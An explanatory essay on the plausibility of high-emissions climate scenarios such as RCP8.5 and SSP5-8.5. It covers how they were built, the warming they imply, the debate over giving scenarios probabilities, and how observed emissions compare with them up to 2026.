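# The plausibility of high-emissions climate scenarios and what it means for catastrophic risk

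## What the high-emissions scenarios are and where they came from

An emissions scenario is an internally consistent description of how greenhouse gas emissions could develop over the coming decades. Researchers write scenarios to explore possible futures, without forecasting which one will happen, and climate scientists use them to calculate how much the planet would warm in each. The highest scenario in common use was RCP8.5 from 2011 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, from about 2017. In both, the world burns several times as much coal in 2100 as it does today and ends the century more than 4°C warmer than before industrialisation. In April 2026 the scientists who design scenarios for the world's climate models judged emissions on that scale implausible and put a lower scenario at the top of the range (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for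 CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*).

A sizeable share of the research on climate impacts used RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario. The likelihood of such high emissions affects both how much weight those findings deserve and the odds of warming severe enough to threaten whole societies.

### From emissions to warming

People emit greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide (CO2) from burning coal, oil and gas. Oceans and plants absorb part of the CO2, and the rest raises the concentration in the air, which traps more heat. Scientists express this as radiative forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other drivers (air pollution, for instance) make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). The planet then warms until it loses as much heat as it takes in. The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is the forcing in 2100, about 8.5 W/m² above the pre-industrial level, though people often misread it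 as a temperature.

Even if we knew future emissions exactly, we could not predict warming exactly, partly because land and ocean may absorb less CO2, or release some, as the planet warms (carbon-cycle feedback). Until 2026 the standard experiments left out this uncertainty by giving every climate model the same fixed CO2 concentrations. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that when researchers gave models the emissions behind RCP8.5 instead, concentrations were 44 parts per million higher on average and forcing reached about 8.75 W/m².

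The other reason is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air. To cover the range of estimates, scientists often use FaIR, a climate model simple enough to run hundreds of times with different settings. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same 841 versions of FaIR. Those versions match past warming, ocean heat uptake, and the climate sensitivity estimated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Their median sensitivity is 3°C, with a 5th–95th percentile range of 2.0–5.1°C.

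For CO2, total emissions matter far more than their timing. Methane leaves the air fairly quickly, but the warming from CO2 lasts for millennia unless people remove the gas. CO2 also contributes by far the largest part of the forcing. For these reasons, the forcing a scenario reaches in 2100 tracks its cumulative CO2 emissions over the century, as van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues (2011) found in *The representative concentration pathways*.

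In the 2026 FaIR runs, warming closely tracks cumulative CO2 emissions. SSP1-1.9, a scenario of very rapid cuts, adds about 110 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100 and warms the planet by 1.5°C. SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario of its generation, adds 5,140 billion tonnes and gives 3.7°C. SSP5-8.5 adds roughly 7,600 billion and gives about 4.6°C. Each further 1,000 billion tonnes therefore adds around 0.4°C, though this is only a rule of thumb because the scenarios also differ in methane and other gases. At a middling climate sensitivity, the world cannot get near 4.5°C of warming by 2100 without burning an enormous amount of carbon, which is why the dispute over RCP8.5 is largely about coal.

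### Who makes the scenarios

The emissions figures come from integrated assessment models, which link population, the economy, energy and land use to emissions. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria used its model, MESSAGE, to produce RCP8.5. MESSAGE divides the world into 11 regions and runs through this century in ten-year steps. The modellers enter assumptions about population, income growth, the amount of fuel in the ground and how quickly each technology will improve. MESSAGE then searches for the cheapest energy system that meets demand, and the mix of fuels in that system determines the emissions.

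Results of this kind depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions. In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) assumed that the cost of renewables would fall by less than 10% with each doubling of capacity. On that assumption, fossil fuels remain cheaper for the whole century, and the model's optimisation cannot change that.

Climate models take so much computing time that modelling centres can run only a handful of scenarios, so they need to agree on which. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme, coordinates dozens of these centres so that they all run the same experiments. ScenarioMIP, a group within CMIP, decides which futures the scenarios should cover. It then asks integrated assessment teams to produce matching emissions, and the centres run one version of each scenario, called the "marker", in their climate models. The IPCC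 then assesses the published results, along with many other scenarios, but it does not design scenarios, run models or decide when to retire a scenario.

Many people think the IPCC develops these scenarios, which is understandable because it published its own in a special report in 2000. It later asked researchers to develop a new set, the RCPs, though their four forcing levels emerged from discussions at an IPCC expert meeting in September 2007. The IPCC had a smaller role in the 2026 scenarios. ScenarioMIP consulted it, and van Vuuren described its input as "no different from any other review comment". In May 2026, US president Donald Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, pointed out that the IPCC had neither developed RCP8.5 nor published anything calling it wrong.

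### From A1FI to RCP8.5

The highest-emissions scenario in the IPCC's 2000 Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) was A1FI, where "FI" stands for "fossil intensive". Climate modellers used the SRES scenarios for the IPCC assessments of 2001 and 2007. All the SRES scenarios were baselines, meaning that they assumed no climate policy. Researchers use baselines to compare a world with some climate policy against a world without it.

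By the late 2000s the SRES scenarios were out of date. Climate modellers needed new inputs by 2010, in time for the IPCC's next assessment in 2013, and building a full set of social and economic storylines would have taken too long. The researchers therefore started by picking a few levels of forcing from scenarios already in print, gave those to the climate modellers, and left the storylines for later. The review behind the choice covered 324 published scenarios, of which 37, from seven modelling teams, met the selection criteria. The four resulting "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) are roughly 2 W/m² apart, so that climate models would produce visibly different results for each. The designers chose an even number so that there would be no obvious middle scenario.

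RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs that modellers had built as a baseline. Its forcing was near the 90th percentile of the baselines then in the literature, and about 40 published scenarios reached a similar level. The 90th percentile does not mean a one-in-ten chance, because the published scenarios reflected the questions and habits of modelling teams and were not chosen as a representative sample of possible futures. Van Vuuren and colleagues attached no likelihood to any RCP in their 2011 overview. Riahi and colleagues, however, described RCP8.5 as a "high-emission business as usual scenario", and many later papers called it just "business as usual".

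### Two routes to 8.5 watts

RCP8.5 descends from an SRES scenario called A2, not from A1FI. It assumes that population reaches 12 billion in 2100. Average income rises slowly to about $20,000 a year (in 2005 dollars), well below the median of comparable scenarios, and the gap between rich and poor countries narrows little. Technology also improves slowly, and the energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5% a year, compared with a historical average of about 1%. Countries trade little energy and rely on domestic sources, often coal.

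Energy demand almost triples over the century, and fossil fuels meet most of it. Conventional oil grows scarce, oil and gas prices roughly double by mid-century, and producers turn to tar sands, oil shale and, increasingly, liquid fuel made from coal. After 2050, though, nuclear power and biomass supply a large part of electricity. Annual greenhouse gas emissions triple, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100, and CO2 emissions over the century total about 7,300 billion tonnes.

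Estimates of how much coal use grows under RCP8.5 differ. Riahi and colleagues described an almost ten-fold increase by 2100. Hausfather's 2019 article put coal use in 2100 at 6.5 times the level when he wrote, and two critics cited by McSweeney and colleagues gave a figure of five-fold growth in 2017. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting year, because world coal use rose by nearly half in the decade before RCP8.5 appeared. Roughly five-fold is a fair estimate of the growth from recent levels.

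The storylines that the RCPs had skipped were published in 2017, about five years late, as the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). Only the fifth of the five SSPs produced emissions high enough for 8.5 W/m². *Fossil-fueled development (SSP5)* (Kriegler, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) describes a world close to the opposite of RCP8.5's. Population peaks at around 8.6 billion in the 2050s and falls to 7.4 billion by 2100. Incomes rise steeply and converge, until the average person earns between $120,000 and $160,000 a year, depending on the region. (These figures are adjusted for local prices, so they are not exactly comparable with the $20,000 in RCP8.5, but no adjustment would close that gap.) People travel a great deal and eat a lot of meat, and they use fossil fuels because these are plentiful and governments support them.

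In this scenario, oil production doubles by 2050 and then declines, while gas production quadruples by about 2070. As both fuels become more expensive, coal later returns as the main source of electricity and as a raw material for liquid fuel. The international coal trade grows to as much as five times the size of today's oil and gas markets. Greenhouse gas emissions reach the equivalent of about 150 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, and forcing reaches 8.7 W/m² in 2100.

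The version of SSP5-8.5 that climate modellers use came from one integrated assessment model, REMIND-MAgPIE. Its CO2 emissions were higher than those of the three other models that ran the same storyline, which was already the one with the highest emissions. Kriegler and colleagues also left out any effect of climate change on the economy, as is usual in a baseline, so their world of 2100 is rich and its growth is unaffected by about 5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels.

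Both scenarios reach the same forcing partly because modellers looked for scenarios at that level. Even so, very high emissions do not depend on one particular set of assumptions about population or growth, so showing that a population of 12 billion is unlikely does not rule out 8.5 W/m². But both scenarios do require a vast expansion of coal, much of it turned into liquid fuel.

The fourth generation, CMIP7 High, appeared in 2026. It represents emissions "as high as plausible" if governments roll back their climate policies. Its total CO2 emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about half those of SSP5-8.5.

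### How much warming they imply

Published warming figures for these scenarios range from 4.2°C to about 5°C, and people often quote them without saying which model or years they refer to. The table gives the main figures, all relative to pre-industrial temperatures.

| Scenario | Source of the estimate | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | IPCC fifth assessment, 2013 | 2081–2100 | 4.3°C | 3.2–5.4°C ("likely") |
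| SSP5-8.5 | IPCC sixth assessment, 2021 | 2081–2100 | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C ("very likely") |
| A1FI | FaIR runs by Hausfather, 2026 | 2100 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C (5–95%) |
| RCP8.5 | FaIR runs by Hausfather, 2026 | 2100 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C (5–95%) |
| SSP5-8.5 | FaIR runs by Hausfather, 2026 | 2100 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C (5–95%) |

The period accounts for most of the gap between the IPCC's numbers and the FaIR ones. The years 2081–2100 centre on about 2090, and in these scenarios the planet is still warming fast at that point. For SSP5-8.5, FaIR gives 4.2°C as the average of those twenty years and 4.6°C for 2100 itself. (Another comparison in the same article gives 4.7°C.)

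The choice of model also has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Over the same twenty years, the IPCC's sixth assessment gives 4.4°C for SSP5-8.5, 0.2°C more than FaIR. Hausfather attributes the difference to how the IPCC's assessment differs from the settings of his FaIR runs.

RCP8.5 comes out 0.3°C warmer than SSP5-8.5 when both are run through the same climate model, FaIR. SSP5-8.5 has about 20% higher CO2 emissions at the end of the century, but RCP8.5 has considerably more methane and nitrous oxide, which more than offset the difference in CO2. The IPCC's warming estimate rose slightly between its two reports, from 4.3°C for RCP8.5 to 4.4°C for SSP5-8.5, probably because of newer climate models and methods rather than a more extreme scenario.

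In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, so the ranges in the first two rows of the table can't be compared directly. The fifth assessment was much less certain than its narrower range suggests. More important for catastrophic risk, every range in the table assumes a fixed emissions path and varies only the climate's response. The 6.2°C at the top of the SSP5-8.5 range is the warming if the world follows that path and the climate also turns out to be unusually sensitive, and it doesn't indicate how likely the world is to follow that path.

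## What "plausible" means and why unlikely scenarios are run

The designers of the 2026 scenarios called emissions on the scale of SSP5-8.5 implausible, meaning too unlikely to matter for ScenarioMIP's purposes, but did not estimate their probability. Van Vuuren and colleagues count a scenario as plausible if its outcomes have a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and they set no percentage below which a likelihood becomes negligible. They suggest that a plausible scenario needs a chain of causes that leads to its outcome and fits what scientists know about nature and society. They accept that the judgment is still subjective.

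They use "likely" and "probable" for a scenario with a relatively high probability, given current trends and common expectations about what people will do. The debate also uses two terms that the paper doesn't define. "Possible" is the weakest claim and means only that nothing we know rules the outcome out. "Most likely" compares scenarios with each other, and the most likely of seven scenarios can still be improbable. Any exact path of emissions over 75 years has almost no chance of coming true, so it makes more sense to ask how likely emissions are to end up within a range or above a certain level.

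The researchers who developed RCP8.5 considered it plausible but did not estimate how likely it was. Many readers took it to be the most likely future without climate policy. ScenarioMIP now considers it implausible, though a world that burns as much coal as the scenario assumes may still be possible.

Two people can agree on the odds of a scenario but disagree about whether it is plausible, because the definition depends on purpose. In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for a sensible cut-off between two extremes. Some experts recommended that the yearly risk of a large, early release of radioactivity from a nuclear plant should be no more than one in a million, while few people carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is below 10%. Sarofim and colleagues chose 1% for a high-end climate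 scenario and acknowledged that others might choose differently. A chance of one in 200 falls below that cut-off, but someone worried about the collapse of civilisation would hardly call it negligible.

### Plausible on what conditions?

Most statements about a scenario's plausibility depend on a condition, which people often leave out when they repeat them. Very high emissions are easiest to imagine if no government ever adopts a climate policy. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were both built on that condition, and SSP5-8.5 assumes a carbon price of zero for the whole century. Many governments already have climate policies, so the condition has not been met.

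CMIP7 High, the top scenario of 2026, depends on a different condition. It starts from the present world and assumes that countries weaken or abandon their climate policies, cooperate less and take more interest in fossil fuels, while progress in clean technology slows. Van Vuuren and colleagues consider this plausible but don't claim it is likely. To use invented figures, if such a worldwide rollback has a 20% chance of happening, and emissions would then have a 25% chance of reaching the level of CMIP7 High, the overall chance is about 5%, plus whatever small chance remains without a rollback. Quoting only the 25% would make the scenario sound about five times as likely as it is.

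All the 2026 scenarios, like their predecessors, also assume that climate change does no damage to the economy, farming or energy use. One practical reason is that other researchers use the scenarios to estimate damage, and they would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Another is that integrated assessment models represent only some kinds of damage, often without much regional detail. Van Vuuren and colleagues point out that the assumption matters most for the high scenarios, where damage would be greatest. A hotter world might grow more slowly and so burn less fuel, but it might also have less money and political will for cutting emissions. Including damage could therefore make high emissions either more or less plausible, though slower growth is the more direct effect.

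During the paper's open peer review, one reviewer noticed that the new set still had a high scenario and asked whether the critiques of RCP8.5 were "unfounded and/or ignored". Van Vuuren and colleagues replied that they had not ignored the critiques and that the new scenario stayed below 7 W/m² in preliminary estimates. They conceded that they had not dealt with one of the major criticisms, that the scenarios leave out the effect of climate change on the economy, because the methods for including it were not ready.

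### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

The argument about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios goes back at least to 2000, when the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, including A1FI. It described them all as equally sound and declined to give any of them a probability. In 2001 the IPCC used them to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, again without indicating which parts of that range were more likely.

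Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected that year in *Nature*. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* he argued that policy analysts can't judge how serious a risk is without some idea of its probability. If the experts refuse to provide one, analysts, who know less about the subject, will have to work out their own. Schneider wanted the experts to offer their subjective judgments openly and explain how they had reached them.

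Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeating experiments and counting outcomes, and nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. They argued that future emissions depend on what people decide about technology, policy and the way they live, so a probability for a scenario would be only an opinion that looked like a scientific measurement.

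The same summer, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper showed how users might fill the gap. They gave equal weight to 35 of the scenarios, combined them with uncertainty about the climate, and reported a 90% range of 1.7–4.9°C of warming. Equal weighting is itself a judgment about how likely each scenario is, and the result depends on how many high and low scenarios the original team happened to write.

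Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that nobody can measure the probability of a scenario. But people often give useful probabilities for events that happen only once, such as an election, and they can check a forecaster over time by seeing whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. That check is much harder for emissions in 2100, which justifies wide ranges but is a weak reason to give no probability at all. Schneider's prediction also held up well. Scientists published RCP8.5 without saying how likely it was, and many of its users treated it as very likely. The missing likelihood wasn't the only cause, since the team that built RCP8.5 had itself used the words "business as usual".

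ScenarioMIP's 2026 position lies between the two. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities, arguing that existing estimates depend on choices and judgments that researchers do not widely share. But they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in the middle, because they pushed both ends towards the edge of what is plausible. They also warn against reading CMIP7 Medium, which extends current policies, as the "most likely" scenario. They leave estimates of likelihood to other researchers, some of whom have attempted numerical forecasts.

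This is a reasonable division of labour, but "non-negligible likelihood" is still a statement about probability, with the number left out. To exclude SSP5-8.5 and keep CMIP7 High, the designers had to judge that only the first was too unlikely to include. Readers would learn more if they knew roughly what probability the designers treated as negligible.

### What the IPCC's sixth assessment wrote

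People on both sides of the dispute quote the IPCC's sixth assessment, usually one sentence at a time. The first chapter of the 2021 Working Group I report, which covers the physical science, states that "in general, no likelihood is attached to the scenarios assessed in this Report". A paragraph later it makes something close to an exception, describing the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 as "considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector".

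"Considered low" is weaker than it may look, because the chapter didn't use the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for probabilities, in which "unlikely" means a chance of no more than 33%. Instead, it reported a view from the literature, citing two 2020 articles by Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters. It also pointed to projections without additional climate policy in which CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry stay roughly constant until 2070, far below RCP8.5.

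Critics of RCP8.5 tend to leave out the qualification in the next sentences. The CO2 *concentrations* in RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 could result from lower emissions if land and ocean absorb less carbon than the standard calculation assumes. A low likelihood for the emissions therefore doesn't imply an equally low likelihood for the climate that models simulated from those concentrations.

The IPCC's Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions, devoted a box to the question in 2022. It concluded that high-end scenarios had become "considerably less likely" since the previous assessment but could not be ruled out. It attributed the change to cheap renewables and emerging climate policy. It also listed several ways emissions could still end up very high, including faster population or economic growth and high emissions from land use. It considered RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 useful only as "high-end,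 high-risk scenarios", not as typical projections of business as usual.

The two groups broadly agree on the odds, and neither gave a number. Working Group III called it "extremely difficult" to assign likelihoods when so much depends on human choice, but added that doing so would help people interpret some projections. In slides for a side event at the UN climate talks in June 2023, the IPCC (2023) went further, saying that the likelihood of an individual scenario "cannot be defined". This is hard to dispute if it means only that no single path has a measurable probability, but it contradicts what both working groups had written if it means that no one can compare the chances of high and low emissions.

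In *How to Understand the New IPCC Report*, the political scientist Roger Pielke criticised the 2021 report for assigning no likelihood to any of its five main scenarios. He called this a complete reversal, because the previous assessment had identified one scenario as a "reference". Pielke has a point, since readers who see five scenarios side by side may well assume that they are about equally likely. But the earlier practice also had a drawback, because people soon come to expect the scenario that an assessment treats as the reference.

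### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

"Business as usual" can mean that governments never adopt climate policies, or that they keep the policies they already have. The two meanings were nearly the same in 1990 but very different by the sixth assessment. Working Group I pointed out that SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5 include less climate policy than governments had already adopted by then.

The design of the RCPs probably added to the confusion. Since RCP8.5 was the only baseline among the four, researchers studying what would happen without climate policy treated it as *the* baseline, though it came from near the top of the published range of baselines. According to Hausfather's January 2025 essay on Skeptical Science, *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios*, the median baseline at the time reached closer to 7 W/m² and about 4°C of warming. Researchers considered an outcome like RCP6.0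 about as likely as RCP8.5 if governments did nothing.

Hausfather acknowledges that in the late 2000s many researchers expected about 4°C of warming by 2100 under the policies of the time, and that some criticised the baselines then in use for assuming too much spontaneous progress. He thinks it is hard to rule out that coal could have dominated the century, even if that is very unlikely now.

Treating RCP8.5 as what would have happened without climate policy exaggerates both the original danger and how much policy has achieved. Measured against RCP8.5, progress on policy and technology has already cut expected warming in 2100 by about 1.7°C. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) argues that the average no-policy baseline, at about 3.5°C, is a fairer comparison, which puts the improvement at around 0.7°C.

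Donald Trump similarly misread RCP8.5 as a failed forecast in his May 2026 post, as Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, pointed out.

### The case for running a scenario nobody expects

The main scientific reason for using a very high scenario is that its effects are easier to detect. Rainfall, storms and temperatures vary naturally from year to year and decade to decade, both in the real world and in climate models. As an invented example, suppose that a region's rainfall naturally swings by about 10% between decades, and that each degree of global warming reduces it by 3%. The natural swings would hide the 4.5% drop at 1.5°C of warming, but the 13.5% drop at 4.5°C would stand out.

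Modellers can also reduce the noise by averaging many runs of the same scenario, but the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. A modelling centre would need about nine times as many runs to see the effect of 1.5°C as clearly as that of 4.5°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask centres for at least five runs per scenario if possible, and suggest giving priority to the low scenarios, which are harder to tell apart.

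A strong signal is useful even to people who don't expect 4.5°C of warming. In a high-emissions run the planet passes 2°C, 3°C and 4°C in turn, so researchers can study the effects in the years around each level, regardless of which scenario produced them. They use the results to build damage functions, which give the expected loss at each level of warming. Sarofim and colleagues argue that the hottest point on a damage function should come from a low-probability scenario, because some methods can't extend beyond the warmest model run.

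They also point out that most climate projections stop at 2100. If emissions continue after that, a level of forcing that is very improbable this century becomes more than ten times as likely by 2150. A simulation of 2100 under SSP5-8.5 can therefore stand in for the climate of a later date under lower emissions. The match is imperfect because ice sheets and oceans would have had longer to respond by the later date, but few other simulations are available.

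Some processes may also appear only at high warming. The designers of CMIP7 High want to use it to study the risk of tipping points (thresholds past which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse), the behaviour of extreme weather and the limits of adaptation. High-end scenarios also serve as stress tests. A dam designed only for the average flood will eventually fail in a larger one, and several researchers have called for more study of the worst climate outcomes for the same reason.

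### The case against

The strongest objection to running unlikely scenarios is that readers mistake the results for forecasts. When scientists run a scenario to get a clear signal, the resulting maps, headline figures and press releases rarely include the caveat that the results depend on the scenario's assumptions. A study that reports crop losses in 2080 "under RCP8.5" is accurate, but most people will think it predicts crop losses in 2080. The history of the label "business as usual" suggests that careful wording by the designers does little to prevent this, since even specialists misread the scenario when they had the definitions available.

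Using a high-emissions run to study lower levels of warming also has technical limits. According to Working Group I's chapter, global temperature alone does not determine a region's climate. Rainfall depends partly on air pollution and on which gases caused the warming, and regional climate also depends on whether the planet is still warming or has stabilized. Sea level responds so slowly that it will be higher 150 years after 1°C of warming than 50 years after. A model run that passes quickly through 2°C on the way to 4.5°C therefore poorly represents sea level in a world that stays at 2°C.

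Computing time is also limited, so running an improbable scenario leaves less time for more probable ones. *Pathways to next generation scenarios for CMIP7* (van Vuuren, Tebaldi and O'Neill, 2023) reports that most participants at a ScenarioMIP workshop in June 2023 wanted the project to prescribe only plausible scenarios and leave idealised ones to other research exercises. CMIP already has standard experiments that raise the CO2 concentration without any assumptions about coal or population. Researchers who want a strong signal can use those, and nobody is likely to mistake them for a forecast.

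That seems the better option for studying physical processes. It doesn't fully replace high-end scenarios for research on impacts, which also needs air pollution, land use and other gases to change consistently. CMIP7 High should be warm enough for most of that work, although it will provide less data for the hottest end of damage functions than SSP5-8.5 did. Sarofim and colleagues, who defend the use of the highest scenarios, agree that a good reason to include one in an analysis does not make it the most plausible future.

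### Too much research on extreme warming, or too little?

Pielke and Justin Ritchie, an energy researcher and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, used Google Scholar to count papers that used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), they reported more than 8,500, almost 7,200 of them using RCP8.5. They argued that the research community had come to treat an unrealistic scenario as the world's likely future without climate policy.

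The figure measures how often the scenarios appear in papers, not how often researchers misuse them. A keyword search can't distinguish papers that call RCP8.5 business as usual from those that present it as an extreme case, run it alongside RCP4.5 for comparison, or mention it only briefly. Still, even if only a modest share of the papers called it business as usual, that would be hundreds of studies in 18 months, after Hausfather and Peters had warned in *Nature* against doing so.

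Florian Jehn and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Betting on the best case* (2021). They counted mentions of each level of warming in IPCC reports and compared the counts with estimates of how likely each level was. The reports mentioned 1.5°C and 2°C far more often than their probabilities justified, and gave warming of 3°C and above too little attention for its likelihood, let alone for the harm it could do. In a 2022 follow-up study, they found that the IPCC's assessment reports had come to focus more on lower temperatures over time.

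This result depends on the probabilities that Jehn and colleagues used. Anyone who accepts the 2026 verdict on SSP5-8.5 should expect a smaller gap, because a lower chance of high emissions makes warming above 3°C less likely. Attention would still be low relative to the potential harm, because a 4°C world could be much more than twice as bad as a 2°C one.

Both findings can be true because the two studies measured different things. Pielke and Ritchie counted papers by the emissions scenario they used, while Jehn and colleagues counted mentions of temperatures in IPCC reports. A paper can use RCP8.5 and never discuss 4°C, for example if it looks at 2050, when the scenarios have not yet diverged much, or if it uses the run only to find out what happens at 2°C. A search for "4°C" would also miss an IPCC passage that names RCP8.5 without giving a temperature. The IPCC also has a reason to concentrate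 on low warming, since governments agreed in the 2015 Paris Agreement to aim for 1.5°C and "well below" 2°C, and then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C.

Thousands of papers can use an extreme scenario while the consequences of extreme warming for whole societies remain poorly studied. Researchers can fairly easily run RCP8.5 through a model of maize yields or river flow and publish the change by 2100. Far fewer have tried to work out what several such changes at once would do to food prices, migration and governments, which is much harder.

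## Observed emissions compared with the scenarios

The RCPs use historical emissions up to 2005 and projected emissions after that, so the projections can now be compared with about twenty years of data. In 2020 two groups of scientists made the comparison and reached opposite conclusions about RCP8.5, mainly because they disagreed over which emissions to count and how to add them up.

### How to check a scenario against the record

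Before climate modellers use a set of scenarios, researchers adjust them all to match observed emissions in one common year, a step known as harmonisation. That year was 2005 for the RCPs and 2015 for the SSPs. Every scenario in a set therefore agrees with the record at the start and can't move far from it in the first few years, so an early match is weak evidence for any of them. Cumulative fossil emissions from 2005 to 2020 are only about 8% higher in RCP8.5 than in RCP4.5, although RCP8.5's annual emissions are nearly seven times as large by 2100.

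It also matters whether the comparison includes land use. Researchers calculate fossil emissions from data on energy and cement production (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, 2026). They estimate emissions from land-use change, mostly deforestation, with "bookkeeping" models that track how much carbon land gains or loses when people clear it or let it regrow. These estimates are much less certain, and the definition of land-use emissions also varies. *Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways* reports a gap of about 5.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year between the land-use figures in integrated assessment models and those in countries' own inventories, which is as large as most estimates of land-use emissions themselves.

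One can compare observed emissions with a scenario year by year or as a cumulative total from the starting year. The cumulative total is the better guide to warming, but it responds slowly to changes in emissions, and a figure that is too high for fossil fuels can offset one that is too low for land use. Annual emissions show a divergence sooner, though a recession or a war can move them off trend for a year or two.

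### The record up to 2026

The standard record of emissions is the Global Carbon Budget, which an international team of researchers updates every year. Fossil emissions rose from about 25 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2000 to more than 33 billion in 2010, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. They reached 38.4 billion in 2025, and Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion for 2026. Including land use, total emissions were 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 and are projected to reach a record 43.3 billion in 2026. The total grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

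The table sets the record beside the two RCPs. The RCP columns use the published scenario data, interpolated between decades where necessary.

| | Observed | RCP4.5 | RCP8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2 in 2010 (billion tonnes) | over 33 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Fossil CO2 in 2025 (billion tonnes) | 38.4 | about 38 | about 46 |
| Fossil CO2 in 2050 (billion tonnes) | – | about 40 | about 74 |
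| CO2 concentration in 2026 (parts per million) | 427.7 | about 425 | about 435 |

In 2010 emissions were slightly above both RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. By 2025 they were almost exactly at the level of RCP4.5 and about 17% below RCP8.5. McSweeney and colleagues likewise report that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. Twenty years of data can't show whether emissions will continue to follow RCP4.5, in which climate policy makes fossil emissions peak around 2040 and then fall by more than half by 2080.

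The small fall projected for 2026 isn't much evidence of a peak. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes it largely to the oil shock from the Iran conflict and gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Emissions also fell in the early 1990s, in 2009 and in 2020 (by 5.7%), and each time they later rose to new highs.

The emissions record changes with each edition of the budget. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025) reported that the previous budget projected total emissions of 42.2 billion tonnes for 2025. The new budget's figure is 42.8 billion, a difference of more than four years' growth at the recent rate. Part of the increase comes from new research on how much CO2 cement reabsorbs as it ages, which raised estimated fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year throughout the record. Revisions of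 this size can change whether total emissions look flat or slowly rising, but they are too small to close the gap of 8 billion tonnes with RCP8.5.

### The exchange of 2020

In early 2020, Hausfather and Peters warned in *Nature* against calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" and argued that the scenario was becoming less plausible every year. That August, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended it in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They added up all CO2 emissions since 2005, including those from land use, and found that RCP8.5 was within 1% of the observed total. RCP8.5 was slightly too low, according to *The debate over the United Nations energy emissions projections* in Eos.

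To project future emissions, Schwalm and his co-authors started with two projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that analyses energy markets. One kept existing policies in place and the other added policies that governments had announced. Both covered only CO2 from energy use, so they assumed that industry would account for 10% of total emissions and extended land-use emissions along a straight line fitted to 2005–2019. RCP8.5 came closest to the resulting totals for 2030, but by 2050 the totals fell between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. They still recommended RCP8.5 for mid-century because their totals left out any extra CO2 that soils and forests might release as the planet warms.

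Schwalm and Duffy's argument was more about planning than about 2100. In *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, an article from the Woodwell Climate Research Center, where they worked, they argue that people making decisions now mostly need to know about the next few decades. They also considered lower-emissions scenarios poor descriptions of 2005–2020, because those scenarios assumed cuts that never happened.

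Hausfather and Peters replied that the result depended on land-use emissions. They said Schwalm and his colleagues had used a very uncertain series for these emissions and assumed that it would keep rising, while all the RCPs and SSPs include a decline. They added that growth in fossil emissions was slowing and that, by their count, both IEA projections were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5 in 2030 and 2050. Schwalm's group answered that what matters for the climate is the CO2 in the air, whatever its source. They maintained that RCP8.5 best matched observed concentrations and that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a research centre at the University of Victoria in Canada, reviewed the exchange and found the two positions largely complementary. It considered RCP8.5 still useful for planning up to mid-century,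 but thought "high-emissions scenario" a better name for it than "business as usual".

Schwalm and colleagues were also inconsistent about probability. They wrote that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a scenario, but cited a 2018 statistical study that estimated a 35% chance of emissions exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100.

### What later data did to each claim

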